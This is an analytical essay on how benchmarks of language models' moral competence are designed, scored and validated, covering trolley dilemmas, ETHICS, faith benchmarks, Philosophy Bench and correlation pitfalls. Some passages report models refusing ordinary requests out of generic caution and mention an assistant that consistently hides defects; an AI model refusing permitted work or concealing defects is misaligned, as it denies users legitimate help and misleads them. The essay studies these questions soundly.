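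The experiment began as a description of people's preferences. Some of the researchers behind it later suggested using about 500,000 of the responses to automate decisions, as LaCroix recounts in *A Category Mistake*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He points out that researchers start by asking for the ethically correct decision, then substitute the decision that a majority prefers, and end up with the one that most survey respondents *say* they prefer. These respondents are also unlikely to represent everyone else.

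A survey can establish that most people judge something wrong, but not, by itself, that it is wrong. The two claims differ in meaning, because someone can think the majority is mistaken without contradicting themselves, as opponents of slavery did in societies that accepted it. To infer the second claim from the first, we need a further premise, for example that these respondents usually answer questions of this kind correctly.

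That premise is sometimes plausible. LaCroix argues that people's judgements have no necessary connection to moral correctness, and infers that the two are "orthogonal", or unrelated. This doesn't follow, because a smoke alarm has no necessary connection to a fire but is still evidence of one. Human judgements are better evidence when the people know the relevant facts, have nothing to gain from the answer and still agree after hearing objections. Volunteers judging imaginary car crashes meet few of these conditions.

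### Dilemmas as test items

Trolley problems were the model for those crashes. In the version called Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Some forms of utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise well-being, imply that the bystander should act in both cases. A Kantian theory, on which it is wrong to use a person merely as a means, implies that the bystander must not push. Most survey respondents say they would divert the trolley but not push the person.

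Philosophers find the pair of trolley cases useful because anyone defending a moral theory has to explain the difference between them or argue that there is none. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a paper about abortion, a subject on which more people have fixed opinions.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers misapply moral dilemmas when they use them to validate a system's decisions. He calls this a category mistake, because it uses a tool for probing intuitions and theories to certify agents. An image classifier can be scored on how often it identifies zebras because a picture of a zebra has a correct label. A moral dilemma, by contrast, has serious considerations on both sides, and LaCroix and Luccioni maintain that dilemmas "have no right answer, by design".

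This argument requires no metaethical position, since a convinced realist can agree that nobody should certify cars with trolley problems. But "by design" is too strong, because many philosophers believe that Footbridge has a right answer and use the case to argue for it. LaCroix needs only the weaker premise that informed people dispute the answer, which is enough to rule it out as an agreed answer key.

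A scenario's original purpose does not determine how others may use it, either. Psychologists can use chess problems to study expertise, even though people compose them for fun. A researcher could give a model both trolley cases to see whether it treats pushing differently from diverting, and would not need an answer key. LaCroix himself accepts that some uses of dilemmas in machine ethics are appropriate.

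The category-mistake argument also does not apply to many tests, or to the example of the neglected cat. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models and found that 37 relied on artificial dilemmas. The argument therefore applies to at most those 37.

### Could anyone examine an ethics student?

Universities have long examined students in ethics without first settling whether moral realism is true. An exam might describe the Footbridge case and ask whether pushing the man is permissible. Two students can argue for opposite answers and both get top marks if they state the theories accurately, reason validly and answer the best objection. The examiner needs standards of good reasoning, but people who doubt that there are moral facts do not usually doubt logic.

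LaCroix's two arguments don't count against this practice, because they defeat only the interpretation of a score as proof of good character, and nobody interprets the mark that way. If a university announced that its top students were its most ethical ones, every objection would apply. The marks would be a proxy for character, the questions would cover few of the situations the students will meet, and a gifted liar could do very well.

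Language models can take the same kind of exam. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct arguments about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and then investigated whether the test measured reasoning or only the ability to follow a format. The correct answer depends on the argument in the text, so a model can answer correctly even if the argument's conclusion is false.

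### One model for many moral cultures

In their *Nature* roadmap, Haas and colleagues name three challenges to establishing that a language model is morally competent. One is the facsimile problem, and another is that moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations that vary with context. The third is moral pluralism, which "demands a new standard for globally deployed artificial intelligence". A social worker who advises families about elderly parents usually works in one country and learns what people there expect of adult children, whereas a language model might get the question about the father from users in Seoul, Stockholm and São Paulo.

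Suppose 70% of respondents in one country say it would be wrong to accept the job, and 30% in another. The two groups may be imagining different facts. Perhaps the council in the second country sends a carer every morning, so respondents there assume the father would be fine. Both groups could then share the principle that nobody should leave a helpless parent without care, and the designers could remove most of the disagreement by stating what care is available.

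If the two groups still disagree when everybody knows the facts, they probably give different weight to a child's duties and to her own plans. A designer who uses a single label treats one group as mistaken, while one who uses a separate label for each country takes the controversial moral position that each group is right at home. There may still be a correct answer despite the disagreement, but a designer who applies one country's majority view to the other needs an argument as well as a survey. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the theoretical frameworks behind existing tests come from Western philosophy and psychology, with rare exceptions that drew on ancient Sanskrit tales and on Chinese culture, so the problem is a practical one.

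Benchmark designers have several ways of defending an answer key against these objections. Each supports a narrower claim than "this model is moral".

### Cases that every plausible theory condemns

If the daughter in the item instead emptied her father's bank account and left him without food, utilitarians would object to his suffering, Kantians to her using him for his money, and Christian and Confucian writers to her treatment of a parent. LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that different theories often prescribe the same action. Snoswell and colleagues describe moral ground truth as unattainable, but make an exception for "extreme cases".

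A critic may ask who decides which theories are plausible. The best answer is that philosophers judge theories partly by cases like this one. A theory that allowed people to starve their parents for money would lose credibility, so we can be confident of the verdict before choosing a theory. An error theorist would still say that the label "wrong" is false, but she would be very unlikely to trust a model that gave a different answer to care for her own father.

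The score then measures how often a model recognises clear wrongdoing. It works as a minimum standard, but a percentage can make failures look less serious than they are. A model that scores 97% because it sees nothing wrong with three out of 100 cases of starving, beating or robbing helpless people is not safe to consult. The score does not cover difficult cases, because the designers have removed them, and it will not separate models that all recognise the obvious ones. Even an undisputed case can get the wrong label by accident, as has happened in ETHICS.

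### Agreement with a named population

Designers can also keep the survey and drop the claim that it reveals what is right. The AllFaith Benchmark, which researchers at four American universities released in May 2026, comes with data from such a survey. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 11,250 ratings from 1,125 US adults, who indicated whether they expected religion to appear in answers to ethical and personal questions. CEFE-AI's *Multi-University Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), the research group's own announcement, reports that most respondents expected religious perspectives in answers to ethics questions and that nearly all the models included none.

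This is good evidence that the models' answers differ from what American adults expected in May 2026. In the same announcement, one researcher says that AI "impoverishes rather than enriches humanity" when it excludes religious voices. The survey cannot establish this moral judgement, partly because people can expect something without wanting it. Axios reports the researchers' more careful recommendation that models should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them.

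Agreement with a population is also hard to define. If 55 of 100 people rate the job decision as slightly wrong (−1) and 45 rate it as entirely fine (+3), the majority verdict is "wrong" but the average rating is +0.8, on the side of "fine". Snoswell and colleagues note that different ways of combining judgements give different results, with no neutral way to choose between them, and that the combined judgements can be inconsistent. Suppose the daughter once told her father "I'll always look after you", and three people agree that she has to stay only if this was a promise and such a promise is binding. If one person accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first and the third accepts only the second, then a majority accepts each condition, but a majority also concludes that she doesn't have to stay.

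| | Was it a promise? | Is such a promise binding? | Does she have to stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers to the three questions contradict each other, even though each person's answers are consistent. A model that matched the majority on all three would therefore get full marks even though its answers were inconsistent.

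A score of this kind measures how closely a model's answers match those that certain people gave on a certain date, combined by a stated rule. It does not show that those people are right, or that people elsewhere would agree with them.

### A range of reasonable answers

People who share a society do not usually require one another to hold the same moral views. Following Rawls, Lazar argues that we should ask the same of AI systems, and treats a response as reasonable if it falls within a socially acceptable range and is well reasoned. Snoswell and colleagues describe a reasonable agent in more detail:

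- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range. It might tell the daughter to arrange daily care and go, or to stay until her brother can do more, but not to leave without telling anyone.
- It can justify its verdicts with adequate reasons.
- It is consistent across morally similar situations, so a son would get the same advice.
- Its mistakes are reasonable. Overlooking the brother's weekend visits is an error that people can foresee and guard against.

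The argument for this standard is that we can cooperate with people whose moral views differ from ours if we can predict how they will respond to reasons and trust them to act on the reasons they accept. The same could be true of a model. So far the standard is mostly a proposal. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 compared models with some reference answer, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues describe the first item on their list as "still untouched", which is hard to reconcile with their own count of 10.

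The main difficulty is deciding where the acceptable range ends. If "socially acceptable" means what a society in fact accepts, the standard is again a survey of opinion, and the range will include beating disobedient wives in a society that accepts it. If it means what a society *ought* to accept, the designers are making moral judgements after all. Rawls gives the idea some content, since his reasonable people are willing to live with others as equals on fair terms. This would rule out domestic violence even where most people accept it. But it is a liberal ideal, and Lazar starts from the pluralism of liberal democracies. Some societies that use the same models do not share that ideal.

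The moral assumptions are still weaker than those behind a single correct verdict. People who disagree about the job can often agree that both pieces of advice in the list above are sensible. A high score would mean that a model usually gives defensible answers for adequate reasons. It would not show that the answers are correct, and the daughter could not use it to predict what advice she would get, because two models that always disagreed with each other could both get full marks. Designers would also have to prevent a model from scoring well by listing considerations and always concluding that it depends.

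### A declared tradition or code

A test can take its answers from a stated moral tradition, as The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* does. The 2025 edition used seven religious questions, such as whether God exists, and seven scholars. It recommended that models base their answers about a tradition on the consensus of its adherents. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the French version of the latest edition, covers 46 models and includes scores for ethics.

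Graham and Noble ask models whether adultery is wrong if the user's spouse fully agrees to it and, in a second version, whether it is wrong *in Christianity*. Across all the models, the average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5 without the Christian context and 3.9 with it. They do not expect secular companies to give Christian answers to people who haven't asked for them, and are mainly interested in the size of the gap.

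The two versions measure different things. In the first, the models give a moral verdict, so the score of 2.3 measures how closely their default answers agree with the benchmark's Christian ethics. In the second, they state what a religion teaches. An atheist who had studied theology could do this perfectly, so the score of 3.9 is closer to a measure of knowledge. Neither score shows whether the models' ethics are good unless we assume that this version of Christian ethics is correct. A reader who thinks that consenting spouses may do as they like could see the lower score as a sign of better ethics.

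Changing the standard can also change how models compare. The *FAI Insights Report* (2026) from Gloo, a technology company with its own AI business, scores 36 models against a general standard of human flourishing and a Christian one. Under the Christian standard, scores fell least in OpenAI's GPT-5 family and fell significantly across the Anthropic family. A buyer who saw only one set of results could easily mistake a difference in moral outlook for one in moral quality.

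The standard can also be secular. A hospital could test a model against its own code of conduct. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) includes 150 examples that test whether models can reason under five major ethical theories, much as an ethics exam might ask what a Kantian would say. A good score shows that a model can apply the stated code or theory, but not that the code or theory is right or that the model follows it when nobody mentions it.

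Declaring a tradition does not remove disagreement within it, either. Catholics and many Protestants differ over contraception and divorce, so "according to Christianity" may have no single answer. The designers would have to name a church or a text, and the more precisely they name it, the fewer people the standard represents. LaCroix and Luccioni would probably still welcome both this reply and the survey of a named population, because both make clear which values the test uses and whose they are.

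### Requirements that every moral view shares

The remaining option is to score only features that any moral view would demand. One is consistency, meaning that two cases alike in every morally relevant respect should get the same verdict. Utilitarians and Kantians accept this, as do philosophers who distrust all general principles. A non-cognitivist can accept it too, as a condition on having a settled attitude. Snoswell and colleagues found that 28 of their 69 papers assessed some kind of consistency, and the four conditions of Libert and colleagues have the same motivation.

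Designers must still use moral judgement to decide which differences are relevant when they apply the requirement. If a model tells a daughter to stay and a son to go, most designers will record an inconsistency, but someone who believes that daughters have special duties to their parents will say that the cases differ. Other structural requirements are less widely shared than they seem. For example, a rule that repeated runs must give the same answer would penalise a model that tosses a fair coin to choose between two equally needy patients.

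A high structural score means that a model's verdicts follow a stable pattern, but not that the pattern is good, as the example of the assistant that consistently hides defects showed. A low score is a reason not to rely on the model for advice.

Designers can combine these approaches, for instance by using fixed labels for clear cases and scoring answers to disputed ones for reasonableness. They should then report the results separately, so that good answers to disputed cases cannot offset failures on clear ones.

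## How does a moral concept become a test item and a score?

Writing the answer key is one of about eight choices that designers make on the way from a moral concept to a number. Each choice involves an assumption about how the concept shows up in a model's output, and the score can stop measuring the concept if any of these assumptions is false. Suppose that designers want to test fairness and write this invented item:

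> Priya and Tom washed the same number of cars at the school fundraiser. I gave Tom twice as much pizza because he is my cousin.

1. The designers choose a term, "fairness", and assume that it names a single property. It may not, because people call both equal shares and shares according to need fair.
2. They define fairness as treating people alike unless there is a relevant difference between them. They assume that readers of the score will understand the word in the same way, but many readers would also include giving everyone a say.
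3. They choose a type of situation, sharing out rewards among helpers, and assume that a model's judgements about pizza are informative about its judgements on hiring or housing.
4. They word the item, and assume that it states the relevant facts and that no stray cue, such as the phrase "because he is", gives the answer away.
5. They permit two responses, "fair" and "unfair", and assume that a competent answer is one of them. A model that would first ask whether Tom had missed lunch has no way to do so.
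6. They write an answer key, here the label that four out of five paid annotators chose, and assume that these annotators are a good authority on fairness.
7. They give one point for each match, which assumes that all matches are equally good evidence. A mistake about the pizza then costs as much as approving of a landlord who evicts a tenant for her religion.
8. They average the fairness score with scores for honesty and kindness, and assume that the average means something. A model with scores of 95, 95 and 35 gets the same 75 as a model with 75 on all three.

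Careful work at a later step cannot fix an error made at an earlier one. For example, if the definition leaves out giving everyone a say, using better annotators won't correct the omission.

### From moral theories to labelled sentences

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset to assess language models' knowledge of basic moral concepts. The dataset has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. One part covers commonsense morality, in the format of the item about the neighbour's cat, and the other four are named after moral theories or concepts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios with low agreement because they wanted clear-cut cases, not dilemmas.

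| Part | What the designers took from the theory | Example | The model's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Duties that come from requests and roles | Someone asks for their dog to be walked, and the reply is that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago | Decide whether the excuse is reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | How pleasant an experience is for one person | Biting into a sour apple, or into a laundry detergent pod | Rank the two |
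| Virtue ethics | Character traits | Eric sees a man running for the lift and presses the button that closes the doors | Decide whether a trait such as "rude" fits |
| Justice | Impartiality and desert (what people deserve) | A claim of the form "X deserves Y because of Z" | Decide whether the claim is reasonable |

Hendrycks and colleagues reached the dog item by narrowing deontology in steps. They started from the idea that rules and constraints determine what people must do. They narrowed this to special obligations, which arise from circumstances and earlier commitments, and then to two situations in which people have such obligations: receiving a request and occupying a role, such as teacher. The resulting item doesn't distinguish deontology from its rivals. A utilitarian would also accept the excuse that the dog has already been walked, since a second walk would do it little good.

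The definition used for the justice items leaves out part of what justice means. Annotators labelled a claim about what someone deserves as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make it. This tests whether a claim sounds normal, as many unjust claims do in an unjust society.

For utilitarianism, the designers trained models to give each scenario s a number U(s) that stands for its pleasantness. If workers had ranked s₁ as more pleasant than s₂, training reduced the penalty −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The penalty is about 0.69 when both scenarios get the same number and about 0.05 when U(s₁) is 3 higher than U(s₂). In the test, a model gets such a pair right if U(s₁) > U(s₂).

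However, the workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in the scenario. The task therefore leaves out the central idea of utilitarianism, which is adding up the well-being of several people. The model RoBERTa-large ordered 79.5% of the pairs correctly, yet it gave a higher score to everyone on Earth dying than to the narrator having a severe car accident. Hendrycks and colleagues report this as a bias in the model. The ordering is absurd as a utilitarian judgement, but it is not obviously wrong as an estimate of how much one person suffers.

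The scoring rule also varies between the parts. For utilitarianism and commonsense morality, a model gets a point for each correct pair or scenario, so guessing gives 50%. For the other three, it gets a point only if it judges a whole group of related sentences correctly. A group of desert claims has two reasonable and two unreasonable claims, and guessing gets all four right one time in 16, or 6.3%. Scoring by group is useful because the claims in a group differ by only a few words, so a model that reacts to a single word will usually get at least one wrong.

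A model gets credit for a group of four deontology sentences only if it judges all four correctly, which makes the percentages hard to compare. ALBERT-xxlarge, the best of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, scored 64.1% on deontology and 85.1% on commonsense morality. If its errors were independent, it would have judged about 89.5% of the individual deontology sentences correctly (0.895⁴ ≈ 0.64), so it may not have been any weaker at deontology. The published average of the five parts is 71.0 for this model and 24.2 for random guessing, but both averages mix percentages of different units, so neither is the percentage of items judged correctly.

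### The audit of ETHICS

For *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Leif Hancox-Li and Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics parts of the ETHICS benchmark. Their labels disagreed with the crowdworkers' on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They found that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context. They also found that a model could answer 18% of the deontology prompts just by knowing what is physically impossible. An invented example is a request to water the garden with the reply "But I'm on a plane."

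With a sample of 100, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be between about 12% and 28%. Even 12% is high for items that had already passed a filter for agreement. It is less clear whose labels were wrong. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin consider their own labels more expert, but a philosophy degree does not make anyone a better judge of whether a typical American would find one experience more pleasant than another. They also do not report how often they agreed with each other.

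The finding about impossibility also needs qualifying, because "You can't be obliged to do what you can't do" is itself a moral principle, and a model needs something like it to get from "he is on a plane" to "his excuse is reasonable". But hardly anyone disputes that principle, so 18 items out of 100 is a lot to devote to it.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's main objection concerns the first two steps, the term and its definition, so relabelling would not fix it. Moral theories differ in structure, not in the topics they mention. Rule utilitarians, for example, believe in following rules, as deontologists do, but choose the rules with the best consequences. Deontologists and utilitarians can both value good character. An item that tests whether a model recognises a rule or a character trait is therefore compatible with all the theories. The utilitarianism items are also too narrow because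 they equate well-being with pleasure, which only one version of the theory, hedonism, does.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin add, as what they call a provocation, that moral theories may be the wrong starting point. Philosophers propose these theories to organise moral considerations, for instance by explaining why lying is wrong. Unlike a psychological construct such as anxiety, deontology was not designed to predict measurable differences, so a "deontology score" of 64 starts without the nomological network that Cronbach and Meehl asked for. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin see more promise in questionnaires that psychologists developed with validity in mind.

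A defender of ETHICS can fairly say that its designers never claimed to measure adherence to a theory. They wanted models to know the morally relevant factors that each theory emphasises, such as obligations and character traits, and the items do test some of that knowledge. This defends the dataset as a whole, but it does not justify labelling a column of results "Utilitarianism" when the task is to pick the more pleasant of two experiences.

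Newer models raise a different problem with the ETHICS format. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 items, chosen to exclude those that a model could solve from factual plausibility or superficial cues in the wording. Three people labelled each item, and in three of the five parts they also chose reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of the items.

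The reasons matched much less well. For commonsense items, respondents who judged an act wrong could choose among ten principles, such as harm, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two respondents both chose by the number that either chose. Overlap averaged 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 between one person and another, and 0.69 among the three leading models. The models were therefore not much further from people than people were from each other, but the leading models agreed with one another about *why* an act is wrong far more than people did. An answer key that contains only verdicts cannot measure this difference.

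### Does a refusal reveal a moral theory?

Philosophy Bench, which Benedict Brady released in 2026, uses the names of moral theories to label behaviour instead of sentences. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, it tests models on 100 everyday scenarios, such as one in which a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Three language models judge by majority vote whether a response is more deontological (based on duties) or more consequentialist (based on outcomes). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would violate a deontological principle, and recent Claude models were rated the most deontological. xAI's Grok 4.2 was rated the most consequentialist of the leading models because it carried out requests that others refused.

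Inferring a moral theory from a model's behaviour requires assuming that the model refuses because it gives weight to duties and complies because it gives weight to outcomes, but both behaviours have other possible explanations. The Decoder describes Grok as complying with little reflection on the morality of a request, which sounds more like obedience than a calculation of consequences. Claude differed most from other models on honesty, and in its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those typical of people. A company rule against lying would explain that result without any general commitment to duty. A model may also have learned in training to refuse whatever looks risky.

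One of the benchmark's results fits this last explanation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often when its prompt included a moral instruction, whether deontological or consequentialist. If refusals expressed deontology, an instruction to focus on outcomes should have made them rarer, at least where breaking a rule would do some good. It seems more likely that moral language of any kind made the model cautious.

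Designers could separate these explanations by varying the requests. Suppose an AI assistant handles bookings for a hotel, and the owner makes four requests on different days:

- Kind lie: tell a guest, falsely, that the system lost her booking, so that a family whose house has burned down can have the room. She can easily find another hotel.
- Greedy lie: tell her the same thing so that the owner can sell the room for twice the price.
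- Broken promise: give the family a room that the assistant promised to hold for the guest, and tell her truthfully what happened.
- Bedbugs: send guests instructions for killing bedbugs in their luggage.

| Explanation of the model's behaviour | Kind lie | Greedy lie | Broken promise | Bedbugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives priority to duties | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| It gives priority to outcomes | Complies | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
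| It follows a company rule against lying | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| It avoids anything that looks risky | Refuses | Refuses | Either | Refuses |
| It obeys the user | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The greedy lie alone would separate only the obedient model from the rest. Together, the four requests give a different pattern of responses for each explanation. Designers would need many versions of each request and would have to state the outcomes clearly. If the outcomes were unclear, a model might refuse the kind lie because it expects the guest to find out and the hotel to lose its reputation, which is a consequentialist reason.

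The origin of a rule does not settle whether following it is deontological. People who keep promises because their parents taught them to are still keeping promises, and Anthropic may likewise have taught Claude to respect a duty. Company policy is still a rival explanation, so the list includes the broken promise to test how far Claude's behaviour extends beyond the duties that the company wrote down.

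Even the full set of requests can't rule out rule consequentialism as an explanation. A rule consequentialist who thinks that hotels work best if nobody lies or breaks promises would behave exactly like the model in the first row. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin found this problem in ETHICS. It arises because the two theories can support the same rule for different reasons.

Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably show which moral theory its choice reflects. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 variants of the trolley problem. Models gave more deontological reasons in their reasoning before answering and more consequentialist ones in their explanations afterwards. Judges could therefore attribute the same choice to either theory, depending on which text they read.

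Some evidence suggests that people's moral choices correlate with the moral theories they hold. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* cites a study of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, in which self-described consequentialists were more willing to endorse harming one person to save others. But these participants already held a theory, and the researchers could ask them which. The study does not show that anyone who makes the same choice holds the same theory, let alone that a language model does.

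The scoring also assumes that the judges are not all biased in the same way. Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the responses, and all three come from companies whose models the benchmark ranks. If all three tend to score polite refusals as principled, a majority vote will not remove that bias.

### Votes, experts and preferences as answer keys

An answer key can come from crowd votes or from experts, as ETHICS and its audit illustrate. Crowds can label thousands of items cheaply, and designers can discard items on which voters disagree. For the longer commonsense items, Hendrycks and colleagues used posts from an online forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Such a key records what English-speaking internet users find obvious. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels, and the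 remaining 6% or so will include both cultural differences and ordinary mistakes.

Delphi's developers trained the model on a large collection of crowd judgements. Stanford University's *Benchmarking agents* explains that the developers defend this method by appealing to Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to build ethics from the bottom up out of people's moral judgements. Rawls later added top-down constraints, so that a theory of justice can overrule a widely held belief, but a crowd vote implements only the bottom-up part.

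Experts can supply some of the second half, since they know the theories and the standard objections, but their authority depends on the question. A philosopher is a good judge of whether an argument is Kantian, a nurse may be a better judge of whether a patient has understood a consent form, and neither is a better judge than anyone else of whether an apple is nice.

Designers can ask people to rate answers instead of scoring them against a fixed key. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy,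 thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

The study's title accurately includes the word "perceived", but the headline about outperforming experts omits it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. A separate study partly addresses this objection because its raters included experts in ethics as well as students and people recruited online. It found no significant difference between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. This is a weaker result than finding that GPT-4's advice was better, and it does not prove that the two are equally good.

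Ratings can also reflect how an answer is written and whether raters believe a machine wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students without knowing the source of either. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the advantage to style. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), people preferred the models' moral assessments but agreed less with those they believed a machine had written.

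A difference in tone or length might explain GPT-4o's result, but clumsy human prose cannot, because Appiah writes better than most students. Researchers could check by having an editor rewrite both sets of advice in the same style and at the same length before anyone rates them. If the model's lead disappeared, the original ratings would have measured presentation. Rubrics, which MoReBench uses, reduce this problem by listing in advance what a good answer should contain, although someone still has to decide what to list.

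### High correlation, different verdicts

Designers who collect ratings on a scale also have to choose how to compare the model's ratings with people's, and many use a correlation. *Can AI language models replace human participants*, which Danica Dillion and colleagues published in 2023, compared GPT-3.5's judgments of right and wrong with people's on 464 scenarios and reported a correlation of .95. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height, so a high correlation does not show that the model's ratings match people's.

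In this invented example, −4 means extremely immoral, 0 neutral and +4 extremely moral:

| Act | Average human rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a lost wallet with the cash still in it | +3.0 | +4 |
| Waters a neighbour's plants | +2.0 | +3 |
| Takes the last biscuit without asking | −0.5 | +1 |
| Pretends to be out when a lonely neighbour rings | −1.0 | +1 |
| Reads a flatmate's private letters | −2.0 | −3 |
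| Kicks a dog for barking | −3.5 | −4 |

The correlation is .95, even though the model gives positive ratings to two of the four acts that people on average consider wrong. A second model that halved every human rating and then added 2 would have a correlation of 1.00, yet it would rate none of these acts as wrong. Even kicking the dog would get +0.25.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' moral ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores, while the human averages took 57 different values, so it gave the same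 score to acts that people saw as very different. A designer can detect such differences by reporting, alongside the correlation, the average gap between the model's and people's ratings and the share of acts on which they fall on opposite sides of zero.

A high correlation may also not hold for new items. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in 30 scenarios from the 2023 study to alter their meaning. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and "to shave him" at +0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the two versions at −3.90 and −3.82.

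Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that many of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one in which somebody closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". They report that models match people better on scenarios that people find clear. The objection is fair for the mosquito scenario, but not for every item. Schröder and colleagues also changed a person who pays off debts before buying things for themselves into one who pays them off before buying food for their children. The new scenario is easy to understand. People's average rating fell from +2.56 to −0.32, while the model's rose slightly, from +3.70 to +3.81.

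Averages also hide how much people disagree. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, 27% of bilingual students chose to push a man in front of a trolley, 34% chose to flip a switch and 39% chose to do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both flipped the switch, but no single answer could have matched more than 39% of the students. Dillion, Liu and colleagues found that models capture the range of human opinion better when prompted to estimate the spread of people's ratings, or the share of people who would choose each response. But the test then measures how well a model predicts people's opinions, and a model that correctly predicts that 39% of students would do nothing may give quite different advice when a user asks what to do.

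## Does the test cover the moral domain in the right proportions?

A test can leave out much of morality even if every item in it has a defensible answer. Suppose designers write 100 items about life in a block of flats, and all of them concern residents who hit, threaten or endanger one another. The test under-represents morality because it has no items about lying to a neighbour or abandoning a sick mother. We notice the gap because we already think honesty and family duties belong to morality. Anyone who says a test leaves something out is relying on a list of the concerns that count as moral, and researchers have proposed several conflicting lists.

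### Four maps of morality

Moral Foundations Theory is the account of the moral domain that AI researchers use most, often through questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review. The theory groups people's moral intuitions under five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later versions have six, though not always the same ones. *Separate and unequal* (2026) splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which means giving people what their contributions deserve. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) keeps fairness as a single foundation and adds liberty.

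The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues start from problems of cooperation that recur in human life, such as how to divide a disputed resource. Their theory, morality as cooperation, has seven types of morality, which *Trust and Cooperation* lists as family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property rights. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out that Moral Foundations Theory has no foundation for kin, bravery or property, while morality as cooperation neglects disgust at impurity.

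Curry's group looked for the seven kinds of behaviour in anthropologists' records of 60 societies. The records almost always mentioned them, and always as good. This is strong evidence that all seven belong in the moral domain, but it cannot show that they cover the whole domain, because the researchers searched only for behaviour that their theory predicted.

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral violations, such as shoving someone, from conventional ones, such as chewing with an open mouth. In many studies, people judged moral violations to be more serious, wrong even if an authority permits them, and wrong because they hurt someone. This boundary fits the definitions that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as most common, which centre on welfare, rights, justice and fairness. It would exclude much of what Moral Foundations Theory places under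 authority and sanctity. Kelly and Stich (2007) recount that psychologists who followed Turiel have argued since the 1970s that the distinction is psychologically real and important, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes continuing debates over both claims.

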